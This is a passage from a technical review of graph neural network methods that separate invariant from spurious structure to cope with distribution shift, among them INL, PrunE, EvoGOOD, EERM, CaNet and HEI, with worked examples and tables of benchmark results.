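| $v$ to $a$ | 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| $v$ to $b$ | −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| $a$ to $b$ | −2.25 + 0.25 = −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The variant weight is 1 minus the invariant weight. In matrix form, with $A$ for the table of edges in the ego-graph, $X$ for its features and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry,

$$A^I = M \odot A, \quad X^I = M^X \odot X, \qquad A^S = A - A^I, \quad X^S = X - X^I$$

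The feature mask $M^X$ is simpler than the edge mask. It has one weight per feature, and every node in the graph shares the same weights. If a feature's weight is 0.9 and a paper's value for that feature is 0.4, then 0.36 goes to the invariant subgraph and 0.04 to the variant one.

A second graph network then runs message passing on $A^I$ and $X^I$. Before any normalisation, $v$ receives 88% of $a$'s message and 27% of $b$'s. A two-layer classifier turns the resulting vector into a label. A third network uses $A^S$ and $X^S$ to cluster the nodes into inferred environments, which the training penalty compares.

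In the published algorithm, the clustering step assigns each node to its most likely environment, and gradients cannot pass back through that choice. The masks therefore learn only from the prediction loss and the penalty. The variant subgraph is what the invariant subgraph leaves out, and INL does not directly train it to describe environments.

### Why the weights are soft, and what a training step costs

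A mask of zeros and ones would better match the idea of two separate subgraphs, but finding the best one means searching over combinations of links. A paper with 14 links, about the average in ogbn-arxiv, has $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ possible masks on those links alone, and links between its neighbours multiply the number further. Li and colleagues consider this search intractable on large graphs. Ordinary gradient descent can adjust weights between 0 and 1, because a small change in a weight makes a small change in the loss.

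Li and colleagues could still have learned a separate soft weight for every edge in every ego-graph. Explanation tools such as GNNExplainer had already taken this approach, optimising soft masks on edges and features to show which of them a trained network's prediction depends on. Li and colleagues object that separate masks cannot share knowledge between nodes, so weights learned for one paper's citations don't help with the next paper's. A shared network can apply what it learns to other nodes and score edges it has never seen. INL needs this because its test nodes are absent during training and would have no stored weights.

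The cost of a training step, by Li and colleagues' analysis, is of order

$$|E|\,d + |V|\,d^2$$

for $|E|$ edges, $|V|$ nodes and vectors of length $d$. On the full ogbn-arxiv graph, with $d = 128$, the first term is about 0.15 billion and the second about 2.8 billion. On ogbn-proteins, a protein network with 39.6 million edges and $d = 256$, the terms are about 10.1 and 8.7 billion. An ordinary graph network has the same formula, and Li and colleagues conclude that INL's cost is on a par with existing methods.

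The formula leaves out constant factors, which are large here. INL runs 20 rounds of clustering in every training epoch, and each round needs a pass through the third network. One epoch therefore takes roughly 22 network passes, compared with one in ordinary training. Li and colleagues timed an epoch on Citeseer and found that INL took about as long as the other methods they tested, some of which are also slow. Citeseer has only 3,327 papers, so this timing is weak evidence of INL's speed on graphs with millions of edges.

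### Limits of the design

The formula defines the edge mask separately for each ego-graph, so in principle a citation could be invariant for one central paper and variant for another. But the amount of computation can be proportional to the number of edges in the graph only if the network runs once over the whole graph and gives each edge a single weight. A citation between two famous papers then has the same weight in the ego-graph of every paper that cites them, even where its relevance differs.

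The dot product also biases INL towards treating links between similar nodes as invariant. Two nodes with identical vectors always get a weight of at least 0.5, because a vector's dot product with itself cannot be negative. This bias is reasonable in a homophilous citation graph, but Li and colleagues create the variant edges in the synthetic graphs by joining nodes with similar variant features. On these graphs, the network has to learn to leave those features out of its vectors before it can recognise the edges as variant.

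INL shares one feature mask between all nodes, so a feature cannot count as invariant in one part of the graph and variant in another. For example, a high citation index might be a lasting sign of the subject in one field but only a temporary sign in a field that is briefly fashionable, and INL gives it the same weight in both.

The next layer can undo a soft feature mask. If the mask multiplies a feature by 0.1, the next layer can multiply it by 10, and the prediction is the same as without the mask. Only a weight of exactly zero deletes the feature. Edge weights are harder to undo because they differ between neighbours whose messages the network adds together.

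An edge with weight 0.5 sits equally in both subgraphs, so the predictor and the clustering step each see half of it. A dot product of zero gives this weight, so a network whose initial vectors are small starts training with two nearly identical subgraphs. Nothing in the published objective pushes the weights away from the middle. That objective is

$$\text{average}_e\, R^e + \lambda\, \text{trace}\left(\text{Var}_e\left(\nabla_\theta R^e\right)\right)$$

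where the second term is the invariance penalty, which measures how much the gradient of the loss differs between inferred environments. There is no term for the number of edges kept, and none that favours weights near 0 or 1.

The masks could therefore settle on a weight of 1 everywhere, which would make INL an ordinary graph network with an empty variant subgraph. Only the penalty discourages this, and its strength $\lambda$ was 0.0001 on the synthetic graphs, 0.01 on ogbn-arxiv and 1 on ogbn-proteins. The penalty may also be least effective in this case. With an empty variant subgraph, the clustering has no edges to use, so its environments would be arbitrary and would probably differ little from one another.

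INL's masks did not collapse in this way on Citeseer, where they ranked the true invariant edges and features above the others more often than chance. Li and colleagues also removed one mask at a time and retrained. Accuracy fell both times, and fell further when the training data had a stronger link between label and environment. This is good evidence that the masks help the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how. Removing a mask gave both subgraphs the full set of edges or features, which changed the input to both the clustering step and the predictor. The loss of accuracy could come from worse environments, a predictor that receives more variant features, or both.

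### The graph-level methods INL came from

INL adapts an idea that several groups developed in 2022 for graph-level tasks. DIR uses a graph network to pick out a fragment of each graph. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as looking for the fragment whose relation to the label stays stable when the data distribution changes. GSAT adds randomness to the edge attention weights and learns to reduce it on edges that matter for the label. *A Survey of Out-of-distribution Generalization for Graph Machine Learning* (2024) lists GSAT among the methods that learn invariant subgraphs. CIGA (Causality Inspired Invariant Graph LeArning) extracts one subgraph from each graph and trains the extractor to maximise the information that subgraphs from the same class share.

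INL's closest predecessor is GIL, by the same four researchers. GIL splits each graph into an invariant and a variant subgraph, clusters the variant subgraphs to infer environments, and then trains a classifier on the invariant ones. According to the 2024 survey, GIL was the first method to learn invariant graph representations from a mixture of unlabelled environments. INL applies the same three steps to ego-graphs.

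*CGRL* (2026) disputes that the idea carries over so directly. It argues that in graph classification the causal signal often sits in a fairly self-contained subgraph, such as a fragment of a molecule, whereas the nodes of a single graph are tightly coupled through their neighbours. It considers an ego-graph too coarse to serve as the invariant subgraph in realistic node classification. INL partly answers this objection by splitting the ego-graph instead of keeping all of it, but its single weight per edge is an example of the coupling that *CGRL* describes.

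Even on whole graphs, the early methods had mixed results. Yao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Spurious Subgraphs for Graph Out-of-Distribtuion Generalization*, compared three of them with ordinary training. Each synthetic Motif graph consists of a small pattern that determines the label, attached to a larger base graph that does not. The HIV graphs are molecules from the *Open Graph Benchmark*. The scores are out of 100.

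| Method | Motif, new base graphs | Motif, new sizes | HIV, new molecular scaffolds | HIV, new sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.66 | 51.74 | 69.58 | 59.94 |
| DIR | 62.07 | 52.27 | 68.07 | 58.08 |
| GSAT | 60.42 | 53.20 | 68.66 | 58.06 |
| CIGA | 68.71 | 49.14 | 69.40 | 59.55 |

None of the three is clearly better than ordinary training in any column. Motif scores also vary a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10.9 for CIGA on new base graphs. So selecting a subgraph does not guarantee a better score, even in the setting the methods were designed for.

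### Pruning the variant edges first

Yao and colleagues blame the way these methods look for the invariant subgraph. A few variant edges correlate strongly with the label, and a network trained to identify invariant edges directly may give these high scores and true invariant edges low ones. They argue that most variant edges are only weakly related to the label and are easier to recognise, so their method, PrunE, tries to remove those edges and keep everything else. It makes the same two assumptions as INL.

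PrunE scores each edge with a small neural network that reads the vectors of both endpoints. Unlike a dot product, this can give a low score to an edge between two similar nodes. It then samples a graph in which each edge is either present or absent, using a technique that still lets gradients through. Two penalties act on the edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \left(\frac{\text{edges kept}}{|E|} - \eta\right)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_s = \text{average of } |p_{ij} - \epsilon| \text{ over the lowest-scoring } K\% \text{ of edges}$$

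Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of keeping the edge between $i$ and $j$, $\eta$ is the share of edges to keep, and $\epsilon$ is $1/|E|$. For a graph with 40 edges and $\eta = 0.75$, the target is 30 edges. If PrunE keeps 36, the first penalty is $(0.9 - 0.75)^2 = 0.0225$. The second pushes the lowest-scoring edges towards a probability of 0.025. Both penalties encourage sparsity, which INL's objective does not.

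To test the argument, Yao and colleagues trained PrunE, GSAT, CIGA and another method, AIA, on the Motif graphs with new base graphs. They took the highest-scoring edges from each, one and a half times as many as the invariant subgraph contains. PrunE's selection included more of the invariant edges than the others did, though it missed a few. A longer list from PrunE, five times the size of the invariant subgraph, contained hardly any more of them, so most of the invariant edges it found were near the top. Across all their benchmarks, they report that PrunE beat the second-best method by up to 24.19%.

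The method relies on ordinary training to protect the invariant edges, because they help predict the label. But variant patterns can help predict it too. In the regression example, the variant average gets a weight of 0.8 and the invariant feature 0.2, so a limit on size could remove the invariant feature first. PrunE removes uninformative edges, which are not always the variant ones. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some variant edges strongly linked to the label may remain. The right value of $\eta$ is not known in advance, but they found that 0.5, 0.75 and 0.85 worked well for most of their datasets.

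### Reweighting, representation norms and other selectors

In *Disentangling Invariant Subgraph via Variance Contrastive Estimation under Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who include three of INL's four authors, propose a method that does not need inferred environments. They argue that estimating environments from biased data is often inaccurate. A graph network still separates the variant and invariant subgraphs. The method then applies contrastive learning to the variant subgraphs, training vectors so that similar examples lie close together and dissimilar ones far apart. It uses the result to estimate how strong the spurious correlation is, then corrects for it with inverse propensity weights.

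For example, suppose 90 of 100 machine learning papers cite a famous survey, and 20 of 100 operating systems papers do. Each paper gets a weight of 1 divided by the share of its class with the same citation pattern.

| Group | Papers | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, cites the survey | 90 | 1/0.9 = 1.11 | 100 |
| Machine learning, does not | 10 | 1/0.1 = 10 | 100 |
| Operating systems, cites the survey | 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 100 |
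| Operating systems, does not | 80 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 100 |

After weighting, the survey no longer helps to tell the classes apart, so relying on it does not reduce the training loss. The correction depends on an accurate split. If the mask has put an invariant citation in the variant subgraph, reweighting will also remove the real signal.

Qiu and colleagues also work without environment labels, but they use the norm, or length, of a network's representation. They assume that environments mostly change the variant part of a graph, so the invariant subgraph should be the part whose distribution changes least. In networks trained in the ordinary way, they found smaller norms on shifted test graphs than on training graphs. When they randomly replaced a growing proportion of the edges, the norm and the accuracy fell together. They attribute this to the network's weight matrices, which respond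 strongly in only a few directions, and only familiar inputs line up with those directions. Their method, IDG, therefore favours the subgraph with the largest norm.

IDG's first theorem states that any subgraph other than the causal one shifts more between environments, but an empty subgraph does not shift at all. The prediction loss would normally exclude this exception. A harder problem is that the measurements compare training graphs with shifted ones, whereas the method has to choose a subgraph during training. If a variant pattern is common throughout the training data, it is as familiar to the network as the invariant pattern, and the measurements give no reason to expect its norm to be smaller.

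Other methods address particular limits of a soft mask. *GSINA* (2024) selects a fixed number of top edges with a differentiable operation, which avoids weights that hover around 0.5. *Generative Risk Minimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2025) generates the invariant subgraph instead of masking the input. An encoder gives each node its own hidden vector, and a decoder produces edges and features from these vectors, so nodes no longer have to share one feature mask. *PISA* (2025) addresses the possibility that a label depends on several patterns, which CIGA's single subgraph can miss. An earlier method, SuGAr, extracts several subgraphs and combines them by simple uniform or greedy rules, which *PISA* replaces with a dynamic one.

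Two methods from 2026 address node classification itself. *EdgeMask-DG* (2026) transfers a classifier between graphs, such as different citation networks, where the features mean the same thing but the links differ. It learns its edge masks through adversarial training, in which one part of the model is trained to raise the loss and another to lower it. Its extended version first adds edges between nodes with similar features, whereas INL can only weaken existing edges.

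Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use no masks in *Boundary Embedding Shaping with Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Graph Structural Disentanglement*. They look for nodes near the border between two classes, where more than half of a node's nearest neighbours in the network's vector space have a different label. They then pull each such node towards its own class and push it away from the others. This raised a GCN's accuracy by 3.3% on average and by 5.0% on WikiCS, a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science. However, they define the variant part as whatever differs between the neighbourhoods of nodes in the same class, and their theory does not involve environments, so the gains are not evidence about shifts between environments.

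### EvoGOOD: masking dimensions in a changing graph

Many graphs change over time, and INL has no mechanism for this. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Graph Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Non-stationary Environments*, represent such a graph as a series of snapshots. Their method, EvoGOOD, first computes a vector $h_v^t$ for each node $v$ at each time $t$, by attending to the node's neighbours and combining the result with earlier snapshots. It then masks the entries of this vector, leaving the edges and raw features alone:

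$$H_I^t = M_I^t \odot H^t, \qquad M_V^t = 1 - M_I^t$$

$M_I^t$ selects the invariant entries and $M_V^t$ the variant ones. Each node has its own mask at each time, so EvoGOOD can treat the same entry differently in two parts of the graph, which INL's shared feature mask cannot do. However, after message passing each entry already mixes the features of many nodes, so the mask does not show which citation or word is variant.

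The mask's starting value depends on how much each entry of a node's vector has varied over time, compared with a threshold. As printed, the formula appears to mark an entry as invariant when its variance is above the threshold, although Sun and colleagues describe the invariant entries as the stable ones. Training then adjusts the mask. Variation over time is at best a rough guide to invariance, which concerns an entry's relation to the label. For example, a researcher's number of co-authors may grow every year while its relation to the label stays the same.

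To train the mask, EvoGOOD replaces the variant entries of a node's vector with values from other nodes or times, or from a separate model of how the environment evolves. It penalises the variance of the loss across these replacements, because the loss should not change if the predictor depends only on the invariant entries.

Sun and colleagues tested node classification only on synthetic graphs. In these graphs, the chance of a link between two nodes depends on one factor with a fixed relation to the class and on a second, variant factor. The strength of the variant factor's relation to the class was 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 in training and 0 in testing. The table below gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations, for EvoGOOD and four of the methods they compared it with. DySAT is an attention network for changing graphs with no protection against shifts. SR-GNN corrects for differences between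 training and test nodes, SILD looks for invariant patterns in the frequencies of a node's history, and EAGLE is the team's own earlier method.

| Shift level in training | EvoGOOD | EAGLE | SILD | SR-GNN | DySAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 44.30 ± 4.61 | 41.37 ± 0.68 | 43.62 ± 2.74 | 41.33 ± 2.47 | 40.95 ± 2.89 |
| 0.6 | 42.89 ± 1.42 | 41.11 ± 1.86 | 39.78 ± 3.56 | 40.60 ± 3.45 | 37.94 ± 1.01 |
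| 0.8 | 39.81 ± 2.14 | 37.16 ± 0.90 | 38.64 ± 2.76 | 39.42 ± 0.71 | 30.90 ± 1.97 |

EvoGOOD has the highest average at every level, but its leads over the runner-up are 0.68, 1.78 and 0.39 points, which are small compared with the variation between runs. It loses 4.49 points between the lowest and highest levels, while SR-GNN loses 1.91 and EAGLE 4.21. These results do not support Sun and colleagues' statement that EvoGOOD's accuracy falls notably less than the others' as the shift grows.

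A better test of the mask is a different task, predicting future links in a network of academic collaborations. Sun and colleagues added only the new masking step to EAGLE and measured the AUC, the probability (here in percent) that a model ranks a true link above a false one. Under three increasing levels of shift in the node features, the AUC rose from 88.32 to 89.44, from 87.29 to 87.77 and from 82.30 to 83.35. The complete EvoGOOD scored about 93 at all three levels. At the strongest shift, the mask alone therefore added about one point, while the complete model gained nearly eleven. Adding only the new environment model to EAGLE gave 0.73 points at that level, so most of the gain must come from other changes or from combining the parts.

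## Inferring which nodes share an environment

INL's masks split each ego-graph into an invariant subgraph, which goes to the predictor, and a variant one. The training penalty compares groups of nodes, so INL uses the variant subgraphs to infer which nodes share an environment.

### Why the groups matter, and why data rarely include them

A relation is invariant if it is the same in every environment, so testing for invariance requires nodes from at least two environments. In the regression with four neighbours, the predictor that put a weight of 0.8 on the neighbours' average was right on average where the offset was 0, and 2.4 too high where it was 3. A training procedure can measure and penalise this difference if it is given each node's region. Otherwise, it can detect only a larger average error.

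Random groups of nodes are no substitute for inferred environments, because each group contains the same mix of regions and the errors differ only by chance. Li and colleagues used random groups with two general-purpose invariance penalties, IRM and V-REx. On their Citeseer graph with the strongest link between label and environment, V-REx reached 41.03% accuracy and IRM 42.89%, against 40.09% for ordinary training. The standard deviations were between 2 and 4.5 points, so these gains are hard to tell from noise.

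The groups must also differ enough. Wu and colleagues analyse a linear model in which the variant feature equals the label plus noise and an environment offset, and the offset has variance $\sigma^2$ across environments. Ordinary training gives the variant feature a weight of

$$\theta_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \sigma^2}$$

The weight on the variant feature is 0.5 if the environments are identical and 0.1 if $\sigma^2 = 8$. The model therefore relies most on this feature when the training environments are nearly identical, which is also when there is the least difference between them to detect.

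Most graphs have no environment labels. A social network may record friendships but not which users joined through the same university. Li and colleagues consider environment labels for nodes usually unavailable or too expensive to collect. *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention*, which introduced CaNet, adds that even recorded labels, such as a paper's publication year or a protein's species, may not be informative enough to guide a neural network.

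*Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) instead builds a method that uses the environment information that benchmarks such as GOOD supply. That is reasonable for a benchmark, whose designers created the shift by sorting the data on a known variable, but someone with a new citation graph doesn't know which variable will matter.

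### Clustering the variant edges by modularity

Li and colleagues assume that variant links are denser between nodes from the same environment than between nodes from different environments. For example, papers from one period might all cite the same few famous works. Under this assumption, one can infer environments by finding densely linked groups of nodes in the variant subgraph.

Counting the edges inside groups is not enough, because one group that holds every node contains every edge. Modularity corrects for this. *Modularity and community structure in networks* describes it as the number of edges within groups minus the number expected if the edges fell at random. The random graph used for comparison keeps each node's number of links. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives the formula

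$$Q = \sum_k \left(e_{kk} - a_k^2\right)$$

where $e_{kk}$ is the share of all edges that lie inside cluster $k$ and $a_k$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to its nodes. If edge ends paired up at random, both ends of an edge would land in cluster $k$ with probability $a_k^2$.

Two triangles joined by one edge have 7 edges and so 14 edge ends. If each triangle is a cluster, it contains 3 of the 7 edges and 7 of the 14 ends, and contributes $3/7 - (1/2)^2 = 0.179$ to the modularity, which is 0.357 in total.

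INL arranges the same quantities in a matrix with one row and one column per cluster:

$$B = \frac{1}{2m}\left(C^\top A^S C - \frac{1}{2m}\,\text{diag}\left(C^\top d\, d^\top C\right)\right)$$

$A^S$ holds the variant edge weights, $m$ is their total, and $d$ lists each node's total. $C$ has a row for each node and a column for each cluster, with a 1 marking the node's cluster. The operation diag keeps only the diagonal, so the formula subtracts the expected number of edges inside clusters but not between them. The sum of the diagonal of $B$ is $Q$. With $K$ clusters, INL then minimises

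$$\ell = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{\exp(B_{k,k})}{\sum_{k' \neq k} \exp(B_{k,k'})}$$

This contrastive loss falls when the entries within clusters are large and rises when the entries between clusters are large. For the two triangles, the entry within each cluster is $(6 - 49/14)/14 = 0.179$, since $C^\top A^S C$ counts each inner edge twice. The entry between them is $1/14 = 0.071$. With two clusters, the logarithm and exponentials cancel, and the loss is $0.071 - 0.179 = -0.107$.

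| Division of the six nodes | Entry within each cluster | Entry between clusters | Modularity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster per triangle | 0.179 | 0.071 | 0.357 | −0.107 |
| One end of the joining edge moved to the other cluster | 0.061 | 0.143 | 0.122 | 0.082 |
| All nodes in one cluster, the other empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ordinary modularity accounts indirectly for the edges between clusters, since every edge lies either inside a cluster or between two, and raising one share lowers the other. Li and colleagues nevertheless introduced the contrastive form because, in their view, ordinary modularity ignores these edges. With two clusters, the contrastive loss counts the crossing edges twice, which makes it less likely to divide a graph. Under modularity, two equal clusters score better than a single one as long as fewer than half of the edges cross between them. Under INL's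 loss, fewer than a quarter must cross. For three equal clusters, the limits are two thirds under modularity and four ninths under INL's loss. INL may therefore merge environments with many links between them that ordinary modularity would keep apart.

### Alternating between masks and clusters

Finding the best division exactly is NP-hard, so INL uses a graph network that reads the variant features and edges and gives each node a probability for each cluster. Gradient descent on $\ell$ adjusts this network. One epoch of training has four steps:

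1. The mask network computes the edge weights, and the two masks split the graph.
2. The clustering network takes 20 training steps on the variant part.
3. Each node joins its most likely cluster, which becomes its inferred environment.
4. The predictor and the masks take one step on the prediction loss plus the invariance penalty, which compares the inferred environments.

Li and colleagues expect the two halves to improve each other. Better masks should leave a cleaner variant subgraph, which should give more accurate environments, and more accurate environments should make the penalty more useful for improving the masks.

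To test this, they tracked test accuracy, modularity and normalised mutual information (NMI) while training on the Citeseer graph with the strongest spurious correlation. NMI compares the inferred environments with the true ones and runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. All three measures rose together. This fits the expected cycle, but they could also have risen during training for separate reasons. Holding the environments fixed while the masks trained, or supplying the true environments, would have been a stronger test.

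The NMI also needs a baseline, because some of its rise could come from clusters that follow the labels. In this graph, each node belongs to its class's preferred environment with probability 0.7. A clustering that assigned every node to its class's preferred environment would score about 0.25 if the three groups were equal in size.

INL needs the number of environments to be set in advance. Li and colleagues tried 2, 3 and 4 and settled on 3 for Citeseer, ogbn-arxiv and a co-purchase graph of Amazon photo products, and 4 for ogbn-proteins, whose training proteins come from four species. In a separate sensitivity test, accuracy peaked at 3 on Citeseer, which has three true environments, and at 5 on ogbn-arxiv. The differences were slight, and INL outperformed the best competing method over a wide range of settings, so the number does not have to be exact on these two graphs.

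### What happens if the first masks are wrong

INL starts clustering in the first epoch, before the masks have learned anything. If every edge weight is near 0.5, the variant subgraph is the whole graph with its edges at about half weight, and the environments may still be detectable in it. Half of the edges in the Citeseer test graph are variant. Suppose these all join nodes of the same environment, the original citations are unrelated to environment, and there are three equal environments. Then two thirds of the citations cross between environments, and they carry one third of all the edge weight. This is below the limit of four ninths, so the true division still has a lower loss than a single cluster.

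But the original citations also form dense groups, because papers cite others on the same subject. If the mask is uninformative, clustering may find subjects instead of environments, and this is more likely if the mask swaps the variant and invariant parts. The subject is the label, so the penalty would then compare groups defined by their labels. Suppose 80% of the papers with a certain vocabulary are about machine learning in every true environment. If the inferred groups follow the subjects, that share is 100% in the machine learning group and 0% in any other. The vocabulary then looks maximally unstable, and the penalty pushes the model away from a feature that is invariant.

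Two things limit the damage from a bad grouping in INL. The prediction loss does not depend on the clusters and rewards masks that keep informative edges. The penalty also has a very small weight on the synthetic graphs and ogbn-arxiv, so a bad grouping probably has little influence early in training, though a good grouping may have little influence later for the same reason. INL's accuracy on the hardest Citeseer graph had a standard deviation of 2.50 points over ten runs, which suggests that unlucky starts rarely ruin the result there.

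Partly wrong groups can substantially lower accuracy when a method depends on them more heavily. *Rank2Replace* (2026) measured this on images with known environment labels. IRM's accuracy on its worst group was 61.27% with correct labels, 54.29% with 10% of the labels noisy, and 50.13% with 20% noisy. GroupDRO, which trains for the group with the highest loss, fell from 55.66% to 53.70% and then 50.85% at the same noise levels.

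Qiu and colleagues object to clustering more generally, noting that its groups may not match the real environments. They add that earlier work found the real environments impossible to recover without outside information. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) examines this limit for graphs.

### EERM: generating environments by editing edges

Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), the method of Wu and colleagues, makes $K$ altered copies of a single labelled graph instead of looking for environments within it. They argue that node-level training data are often one graph, with nothing to link its nodes to environments, so there is only one environment to learn from. Even datasets with several graphs often have fewer than five for training.

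A separate generator makes each copy by adding and deleting edges. If $A$ is the table of edges, $\bar A$ the table of missing edges and $F^k$ a table of zeros and ones that marks the pairs to change, then the $k$-th copy has edges

$$A^k = A + F^k \odot (\bar A - A)$$

Where $F^k$ is 1, the formula removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. A limit on the number of changes keeps the copies close to the original. Let $L_k(\theta)$ be the average prediction loss on copy $k$ for a network with weights $\theta$. The network and the generators then have opposing objectives:

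$$\min_\theta \; \text{Var}_k\big(L_k(\theta)\big) + \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_k L_k(\theta), \qquad \text{while the generators maximise } \text{Var}_k\big(L_k(\theta)\big)$$

The generators are trained to make edits that cause the loss to differ as much as possible between copies, while the network learns to predict equally well on every copy. For example, if the network relies on citations to famous papers, a generator can raise the network's loss on one copy by deleting those citations. Edits are all-or-nothing choices without a gradient, so the generators learn by REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes choices more likely when they lead to a high reward.

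EERM trains the network on every edited copy of the graph with the original labels, so it assumes that the edits preserve the information that determines each label. But the objective does not direct the generators to variant edges, and deleting informative citations can easily make the losses differ. The generators also do not edit node features, so they can change which neighbours' variant features reach a node, but not the node's own variant features.

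The other main assumption is that all the nodes in a graph share an environment. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* and INL both assume instead that a single graph contains nodes from several environments. Li and colleagues tested EERM on Citeseer graphs of this kind. It beat ordinary training by 6.0 points when environment and label were unrelated, but by only 0.1 and 1.4 points at the two higher levels of spurious correlation.

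In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, EERM usually beat ordinary training. For ogbn-arxiv, they trained on papers from before 2011. The table gives accuracy in percent for two underlying networks, GraphSAGE and GPRGNN. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give neighbours at each distance.

| Network and training | 2014–2016 | 2016–2018 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE, ordinary | 42.09 | 39.92 | 36.72 |
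| GraphSAGE, EERM | 41.55 | 40.36 | 38.95 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 47.25 | 45.07 | 41.53 |
| GPRGNN, EERM | 49.88 | 48.59 | 44.88 |

EERM performed better in five of the six comparisons, by up to 3.5 points. Its gains on university social networks from Facebook were mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

Memory is a practical obstacle. A full table of possible edits for ogbn-arxiv would have about 29 billion entries for each generator. In the CaNet experiments, EERM ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte graphics card for both Pubmed and the arXiv papers. Zhang and Dai had the same problem with their graph of Amazon products.

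### CaNet: pseudo-environments inside the predictor

*Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* treats the environment as a confounder, a common cause of both the ego-graph and the label. In its example, the task is to predict whether a user of a social network likes basketball. If the data come from a university, many users have young friends and many like basketball, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other.

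Suppose half the users are from a university, where 60% like basketball, and half are from a professional network, where 20% do. Within each group, the age of a user's friends is unrelated to whether the user likes basketball. But 90% of the university users have young friends, compared with 10% of the professional network users. Among all users with young friends, 90% are therefore from the university, so $0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 56\%$ like basketball. Among the rest, only 24% do. A graph neural network trained on the pooled data would learn this difference, even though it doesn't exist within either group.

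The remedy from causal inference is backdoor adjustment. It averages the prediction over environments with fixed weights, instead of weights that depend on the ego-graph:

$$p(y \mid do(G)) = \sum_e p(y \mid G, e)\, p_0(e)$$

The notation $do(G)$ means setting the ego-graph by intervention instead of observing it. With weights of one half, the prediction is $0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 40\%$ whether or not a user has young friends, which removes the spurious link.

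The true environments are unknown, so CaNet infers pseudo-environments. Its inputs are the features, edges and training labels. At each layer, an estimator turns a node's current vector into $K$ probabilities. The layer has $K$ sets of message-passing weights, or branches, and combines their outputs:

$$h_u^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_{u,k}^{(l)}\; \text{branch}_k(u)\right)$$

where $e_{u,k}^{(l)}$ is a randomly perturbed version of node $u$'s probability for pseudo-environment $k$. The training objective is a lower bound on the logarithm of the adjusted prediction:

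$$\mathbb{E}_{q(e \mid G)}\big[\log p(y \mid G, e)\big] - \text{KL}\big(q(e \mid G)\,\|\,p_0(e)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions given the inferred pseudo-environments $q(e \mid G)$. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the inferred probabilities are from $p_0$, which gives every pseudo-environment the same weight. With three pseudo-environments, a node with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.46, and a node with equal probabilities has a divergence of zero.

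The two terms conflict because the pseudo-environments help the predictor only if they vary with the ego-graph, and the divergence penalises that variation. Backdoor adjustment removes confounding only if $e$ stands for the actual confounder, but CaNet's objective does not require the pseudo-environments to match any real condition. Its main assumption is therefore that pseudo-environments that help prediction under this constraint also capture the condition behind the spurious link. CaNet may work partly because several branches make the network more flexible.

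When trained on papers from 2005 to 2014, CaNet improved most over ordinary training on the newest test papers. With a GCN as the underlying network, it reached 59.01% on papers from 2014–2016 (against 56.33% for ordinary training), 56.88% on 2016–2018 (against 53.53%) and 56.27% on 2018–2020 (against 45.83%). On the newest papers it beat the best competitor by 10.0 points with a GCN and by 12.4 points with a graph attention network. On Twitch, a set of social networks from different regions, it gained only 1.0 to 1.4 points over ordinary training with a GCN.

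On the arXiv papers, accuracy fell when a plain average over the branches replaced the estimator, and also when all layers shared one pseudo-environment. So the inferred pseudo-environments contribute something beyond the extra branches, though this does not show that they correspond to time periods. Varying the number of pseudo-environments from 2 to 7 made little difference on Twitch but some difference on the later arXiv papers.

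### HEI: environments from neighbour patterns

Yang and colleagues treat nodes with different neighbour patterns, measured by local homophily, as belonging to different environments. They object that EERM's edits do not reliably change these patterns, so its copies may differ in ways that don't matter. In their experiments on graphs whose nodes have different neighbour patterns, V-REx with random groups sometimes beat EERM, which suggests that EERM's generated environments added little there.

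Local homophily depends on labels that are missing during training, so their method, HEI, estimates it. For each node $v$ it averages the similarity between $v$ and its neighbours:

$$z_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} \text{similarity}(u, v)$$

Similarity can be based on the two nodes' raw features, their features after averaging over neighbours, or, in SimRank, the features of their respective neighbours. A small neural network $\rho$ then turns $z_v$ into probabilities for $K$ environments. The inputs are the graph, the training labels and one number for each node.

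HEI trains a shared encoder $\Phi$, one classifier $\omega$ for all nodes, and a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for each inferred environment. Its objective is

$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\; \max_{\rho,\,\omega_1,\dots,\omega_K}\; R(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(\omega,\Phi) - R_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

$R$ is the average loss, and $R_k$ is the loss with each node weighted by its probability of belonging to environment $k$. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier. In the regression example, a predictor that uses the neighbours' average would need a different correction in each region, so the bracket would be positive. With $x$ alone, the same predictor is best in both regions, so the bracket is zero. The maximisation over $\rho$ searches for the grouping in which the encoder's features are least stable. HEI begins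 with some warm-up epochs because the environments inferred early in training may be poor. INL's published algorithm has no warm-up.

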